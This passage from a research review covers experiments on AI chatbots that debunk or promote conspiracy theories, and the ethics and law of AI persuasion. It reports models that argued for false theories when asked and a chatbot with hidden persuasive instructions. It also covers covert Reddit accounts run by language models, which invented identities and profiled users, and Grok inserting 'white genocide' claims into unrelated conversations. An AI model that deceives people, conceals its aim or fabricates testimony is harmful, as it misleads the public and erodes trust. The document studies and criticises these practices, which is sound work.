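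These conversations could draw on years of investigation, but a model has much less evidence to use just after a sudden event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within eight days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by 7.0 and 7.5 points relative to people who had an unrelated conversation, about half the effect found with older theories.

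Some participants read a static list of the known facts instead. The conversation reduced belief by 5.6 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death, so most of the effect came from something the list lacked. With little known about Trump's attacker, the model relied more on questions and on advice to wait for evidence.

The evidence is less clear on whether one conversation protects people against later conspiracy theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had had the earlier debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But a preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new event, a mass shooting at a Michigan church (−0.5 points, p = 0.75). General conspiracy belief was 3.3 points lower, a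 barely significant difference.

### The same method used to mislead

A model that can change beliefs by presenting many relevant facts might also change them with invented ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

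| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These are before-and-after changes, because no group talked about an unrelated topic. Since people were randomly assigned, the gap between the two columns, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment, can be attributed to whether GPT-4o argued for or against the belief. Dividing that gap into a rise and a fall assumes that belief would not have changed otherwise. This assumption is reasonable, because the control groups in the 2024 experiments moved by only 1% to 3%. GPT-4o therefore seems to have misled people about as effectively as it corrected them.

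Participants also rated the misleading version of GPT-4o as more informative and less adversarial. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them. In the first experiment, however, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points toward the model's position, compared with 7% of the group given the misleading version.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 and had little effect on debunking. It worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not do so. It often argued against the theory instead, and belief in these conversations fell by an average of 14.4 points. If 14.8% of people moved by −14.4 and the overall average was +4.55 before rounding, the others must have moved by about +7.8:

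(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8

Refusals and weaker arguments therefore each explain about half of the improvement. The remaining 7.8 points show the limits of an accuracy rule. Only 5.9% of the model's checkable claims were clearly false, but a model can still mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and omitting context.

GPT-5.2 rarely complied with requests to promote a conspiracy theory, even when the researchers allowed it to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. The other three models in the experiment complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. These figures show how much safeguards can differ between companies, but newer models have since overtaken all four, so the figures don't show how current models behave.

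In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and corrected the false claims immediately, which a propagandist would not do.

### What changes outside a survey

Accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of false claims by 9% or 10% in surveys but by about 2% to 6% in the main field results. Conversations with AI could lose more of their effect in the field, because they require much more effort from people than a short advertisement does.

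Paid participants have a reason to read a chatbot's messages to the end. On a public version of the debunking chatbot, most of the model's messages were longer than 400 words, while most of the users' messages were shorter than 50. Few people scrolling on a phone would read that much from a bot that disagrees with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also recruited from a survey company whose participants are less attentive. Belief still fell by 11.0 points, which is a large effect, but these participants were also paid to stay.

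Participants in these experiments had also agreed to take part, whereas only 12% of Reddit users accepted when Foote and colleagues invited them to talk to a chatbot. People who accept may be easier to persuade than those who refuse. In both the 2024 and 2026 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more. But the 2024 conversations seem to have reduced belief by roughly ten points even among people with minimal trust in AI, so the larger obstacle may be getting them to start a conversation.

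After the conversation, the participant goes back to the friends and feeds that supported the belief. The two-month result suggests that a change in one specific belief can survive this. A more general ability to spot falsehoods may fade, according to a study of a fact-checking chatbot by Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. The study included about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The chatbot took users through five steps for checking whether a real photograph had a false caption. Right afterwards, users were 0.097 SD better than the control group at telling true items from false ones, but a week later, without the chatbot, they had no advantage.

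A page of links and a written explanation each reduced people's willingness to share false items by about 0.12 SD, as much as the chatbot did. The researchers chose these items, whereas participants in the conspiracy experiments brought a belief they cared about and had evidence to discuss. This may explain much of the difference in effect.

Finally, nearly all these results are self-reported. Someone who has just been contradicted for eight minutes may lower their rating out of politeness, though that would not easily explain a reduction that lasts two months. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to measuring behavior by asking participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it, though nobody actually posted anything. After debunking, the share of people who said they would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Misleading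 conversations with Claude and Grok raised it by less than nine points, and neither increase quite reached statistical significance. This suggests that people are more cautious about what they say they would publish than about what they believe.

### Dilution

A public campaign would have to count everyone it approached, including those who never replied. If people who decline are unaffected, then

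effect on everyone approached = share who take part × effect on those who do

Suppose 5% take part in the conversation and it changes their beliefs by 0.5 SD. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 SD. Detecting that effect takes 15.7 / 0.025², or about 25,000 people per arm, by the power formula given earlier. The next table varies only participation, with the effect on participants held at 0.5 SD.

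| Share who take part | Effect on everyone approached | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 SD | 25,120 |
| 12%, as on Reddit | 0.06 SD | 4,361 |
| 100%, as in a survey | 0.5 SD | 63 |

If weaker attention also halved the effect on participants, a trial with 5% participation would need about 100,000 people per arm.

Randomizing people only after they agree to talk, as the Reddit trial did, would require just 126 volunteers. Researchers could recruit them by approaching about 2,500 people. But this design would not measure how people react to an unwanted invitation.

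A supporter of these conversations could argue that low participation matters only if the AI has to start the conversation. People who ask a chatbot whether an election was stolen, or ask Grok for a fact-check on X, have chosen the subject and want an answer, so the effect on participants is the relevant one for them. The supporter could add that reaching even 5% of a large population would be worthwhile because each conversation costs almost nothing. However, the people who start these conversations may not be the ones with the strongest or most harmful beliefs.

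### Offering conversations to the public

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examines what happened when the 2024 researchers opened their chatbot, DebunkBot, to anyone who wanted to try it. The site had more than 30,000 visitors in about four months, but the vast majority did not finish a conversation. Among those who finished and allowed researchers to use their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. Without a control group, these figures can't show how much the chatbot changed people's beliefs or whether it made anyone more certain.

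The visitors also show how hard it is to reach believers. Of those who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% leaned Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Many probably came out of curiosity after reading about the research.

*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes an experiment on X that showed advertisements to followers of accounts that spread health misinformation. The version that appealed to their independence and asked them to follow the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drew significantly more clicks than the others, but the advertisements did not change whom people followed.

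The best evidence of changed behavior comes from a trial that recruited parents through their daughters' schools. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. Teachers invited parents of girls in 180 classes, and 85% agreed to take part. The researchers gave parents in half the classes access to a chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. At least 81% of the parents offered the chatbot used it.

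Over two weeks, 7.1% of the chatbot group had their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the control group. That is one more vaccination or appointment for every 19 parents analyzed, or about 0.26 SD, including parents who never opened the chatbot. Most were appointments, and the trial ended too soon to show how many parents kept them.

Parents' stated willingness to vaccinate did not change relative to the control group. About three-quarters had been willing from the start, and many of their questions were about eligibility, cost and booking. The chatbot therefore seems to have helped willing parents act, which is easier than persuading opponents. Measuring only willingness would have missed this benefit.

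No published trial appears to have randomly offered debunking conversations to the general public through advertisements, forums or messaging apps and measured what people did afterwards. Two 2026 projects come closer, though neither seems to have published results. The registry entry for *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* describes a trial that gave university students in Benin access to chatbots on WhatsApp around the April presidential election, with a fact-checking chatbot for one group. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a trial during Brazil's October elections, in which people skeptical of electoral institutions would have short AI conversations on WhatsApp, which they already use. Its main outcomes, conspiracy beliefs and trust in democracy, are self-reported.

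## Disclosure, consent and who chooses the aim

The people who discussed conspiracy theories with a chatbot knew it was an AI, but many targets in the field trials did not know what kind of account was replying to them. Munger, Bilewicz and colleagues, and Bär and colleagues all used accounts designed to pass for ordinary people. An organization that sends the same replies openly may not get the same results. Advertisements and platform notices don't raise this problem, because users could see where they came from.

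### Praise from a bot

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) compared a bot that disclosed it was a bot with one that appeared human on Reddit. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers' software gave fairly inexperienced users a badge worth a dollar for something they had just written. An accompanying private message began either "I'm a bot, beep boop" or "Hi, Reddit stranger". It then praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, the experiment had nine groups of about 270, with 2,442 observations in all.

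Users wrote back to the apparent human more often than to the bot, usually to say thanks. But no award led people to write more over the next 12 hours. Users who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer posts and comments (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) than the control group.

The researchers had planned to adjust their p-values for the number of tests but reported them unadjusted. Eight kinds of award and two measures of activity make 16 comparisons with the control group, and multiplying the p-value of 0.009 by 16 gives 0.14. They also reported no significant difference in activity between the bot's lottery award and the same award from the apparent human, so the bot label may not have contributed to the decline. The difference in thanks is more informative. If people feel less need to answer a bot, they may also care less about its disapproval, which would weaken replies that rely on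 the target caring what others think.

### Saying what it is and saying what it wants

No published field trial appears to have randomly varied whether an AI persuader identified itself as an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closest in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. This shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

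The trial does not isolate the effect of honesty, because the two groups received such different amounts of persuasion. Four in ten users in the stealth group never encountered a hidden argument. The hidden arguments ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and everyone knew they were using an AI. But the trial shows that people can recognize an attempt to persuade them and still change their minds. Users in the stealth group rated the chatbot as more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they used it about as much as the control group during the trial.

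Survey experiments isolate the effect of the label better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they judged the campaign's methods less acceptable.

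At least 98% of every group, including the one without a label, recognized that they had talked to an AI, so the label added little information. The result therefore can't show what would happen if an account that had passed for a person on X began to identify itself as software. It is also unclear which part of the third group's message caused the negative effect. People may have objected more to the order to conceal than to the campaign's purpose, and an honest campaign would have no such order to disclose.

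In some settings, an AI label might even make a persuader more effective. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued with people about matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who were told they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who were told it was a person, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in disputing it. People may defend their views harder on subjects they care about.

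Warnings about a chatbot's behavior don't reliably protect people either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warning banners above the chat changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels were not enough to make the chatbot's steering clear to shoppers.

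These experiments suggest that a chatbot that relies on facts and arguments loses little effectiveness by disclosing that it is an AI, and may lose more by stating its purpose. They provide much less evidence about short public replies, especially those that offer sympathy or speak as a member of the target's group, which an honest bot can't claim to be.

### Undisclosed accounts on r/ChangeMyView

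The most controversial field experiment on AI persuasion took place on r/ChangeMyView, the debate forum that Srinivasan and colleagues had studied. Users there award a "delta" to replies that change their view, even in part. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts that passed for people to post comments written by language models. The researchers withheld their names from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft describing the method.

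Software first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three kinds of reply. For one kind, a separate model read the last 100 posts and comments by the post's author and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the reply, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes.

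| Who wrote the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Models that also had the author's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| A model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison was not randomized, because the bottom row covers whatever ordinary users chose to write. The researchers also discarded posts that were later deleted, which left only 478 of the 1,061 posts on which the accounts commented. People who stay to debate are probably less likely to delete their posts and more likely to award deltas, and the researchers do not report whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments. If the three groups were equal in size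 and none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. That is still more than twice the rate for ordinary users, so the models were probably good at persuading people, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

Profiling the authors was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference, with rates of 18% and 17%.

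Some of the comments also supported their arguments with false claims about who was writing. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Readers give weight to such people's views because they seem to speak from experience. No group received only comments without invented experiences, so the trial can't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false testimony.

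The forum's moderators did not know about the study in advance. They made it public on April 26, 2025, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database. They also filed a complaint with the university and asked it to block publication. The university answered that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

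Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands. The university then said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully, but this advice was not binding. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. The researchers decided not to publish.

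404 Media also printed the instructions for the profiling model, which stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although none had. Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment, yet the draft presents users' lack of complaints about AI as a sign that bots could blend into a community unnoticed.

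### The case for covert trials

Asking for consent changes who takes part, as it did in Foote and colleagues' chatbot trial, and people who know that researchers are watching may be more polite than usual. The Zurich researchers, who checked every comment for harm, argued that disclosing the AI would have made their study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Another possible argument for their approach is that propagandists can run the same operation without telling anyone what they learn.

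Another defense of counterspeech trials is that someone who posts a slur in public can expect strangers to object, and a polite objection is a small burden. Bär and colleagues argue that people agree to receive public replies when they accept X's terms of service. The researchers also told users about the experiment afterward, and very few opted out.

But agreeing to hear from other users is different from agreeing to take part in research, or to deal with accounts designed to look like something they are not. The low number of opt-outs is also weak evidence of approval, because anyone who missed or ignored the message stayed in. The Zurich team could not make the same appeal to a platform's terms, because it had broken the forum's rules.

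Counting harm person by person also leaves out the damage to a community. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The Zurich accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, but members now have reason to doubt comments written by people too. A user who publicly reconsiders a belief because of a rape survivor's story has also been wronged if the survivor was invented, even if the user's conclusion is harmless.

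Some of these deceptions are more serious than others. Hangartner and colleagues' messages would have been just as true from a declared researcher. Munger had to invent a race for each sender because he was testing the effect of race. The Zurich accounts used false life stories as evidence. The case for secrecy is reasonable when a message is short and true and its sender hardly matters, but very weak when the lie is part of what persuades people.

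Secrecy also limits the use of the results, because a trial with disguised accounts tests only that kind of account. A campaign that will have to identify its bots needs a trial in which the bots identify themselves, so the argument that disclosure would spoil the experiment does not apply.

Other researchers have obtained some form of consent. Matias tested his rule notices with the agreement of r/science's moderators. Velez and colleagues studied hidden persuasion among people who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content. However, moderators can't consent for every member, and paid volunteers may not be typical. The r/ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first. They might well have refused the Zurich experiment, but consent is meaningful only if refusal is possible. Matias, Gilbert and a third colleague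 later called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

### What the rules require

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but kept this date for Article 50, as the law firm Cobalt explains. The duty applies whatever a system's level of risk, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

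This rule seems to clearly cover a model that answers hateful posts by itself. It probably doesn't cover fixed scripts, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The rule's requirements are less clear when a person reads a model's draft and posts it by hand, as in the trial by Bär and colleagues.

Article 50's chatbot rule also requires disclosure only of identity, which made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require ads to carry the sponsor's name and, if personal data is used to target people, an explanation of how. A similar rule for chatbots would require operators of persuasive chatbots to state their aim. Regulators would need a way to check that statement, since a dishonest operator could claim a harmless aim.

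As passed in 2018, California's bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only if the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote. It doesn't cover a bot that hides its identity to discourage slurs or correct a health rumor.

Platform rules can be stricter than these laws. X's automation rules have long barred automated replies to people found through a keyword search, unless those people have asked for them. Many counterspeech trials used keyword searches to find their targets, though people often posted the replies by hand. An organization that wanted to automate the posting would need X's cooperation.

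Reddit has traditionally been more tolerant. Oda and colleagues note that "Bottiquette", its users' code for bots, encourages developers to include "bot" in an account's name. But Reddit forbids deceptive impersonation, and individual forums can ban AI comments altogether, as r/ChangeMyView did. Oda and colleagues also found that enforcement was tightening. Six months into their trial, Reddit hid the activity of two of their human-looking accounts without notifying them.

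### Who decides what counts as hate or falsehood

A persuader can disclose its identity and its aim and still have a bad aim, and its audience may not notice. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI afterward than people whose chatbot argued against one. Someone other than the audience therefore has to check the aim, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be.

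According to bidt, hate speech has no binding legal definition, and the author, the target and a bystander may see the same post differently. The standard chosen affects how large the problem appears. In Jiménez-Durán's study of Twitter, changing how many readers had to agree that a tweet was hateful more than doubled the estimated chance that the company would act on it. Falsehood is not always easier to identify, since the professional fact-checkers who rated posts alongside Grok often disagreed.

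Platforms are best placed to act because they can see all the activity on their services and test a message before using it widely. They also have the most to gain from choosing aims that suit them. A company may reject a message that reduces hate if it also reduces activity, as the Nigerian video did. A platform's owner can also change the aim without telling users. Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. A small shift in emphasis would be harder to spot than these obvious insertions.

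In a democracy, voters can remove a government that abuses such a system, and courts can restrain it. These safeguards are weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely. Officials could label criticism as hate or falsehood in a country like the one where Ferrali and Larreguy studied the harassment of activists. bidt warns that authoritarian governments could use hate-speech detectors to track dissidents. They would only need to change the list of what the software looks for.

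Campaign groups can do less harm than platforms or governments because they can't remove a post or jail its author. Their aims are also often public, but they answer mainly to their members and donors. When the NGO in Ferrali and Larreguy's trial and Twitter disagreed about what was harassment, neither had to persuade the other or the people involved. The victims suffered when the NGO's public replies backfired. Letting each victim choose between a public reply and a private message would give that decision to the person it affects most.

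Users can also decide for themselves, message by message, what to correct. The rating system behind Community Notes makes it hard for one side to impose its definition of falsehood, though it may also block true but divisive corrections. It would work less well for hate speech, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and the group under attack may be too small to affect the result.

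A user who asks Grok whether a post is true has consented to an answer, so the objection to unwanted persuasion does not apply. But the company still controls the model, and people who are sure of a falsehood have little reason to ask. Giving users more control over what they receive also means that an intervention reaches fewer of the people who would refuse it, and in the case of hate speech these are often the people who harm others. Someone who has threatened a stranger has a weaker claim to be left alone than someone who is mistaken about a vaccine. An unrequested reply to abuse is therefore easier to justify than an unrequested campaign to change opinions, provided the sender is honest about who is speaking.
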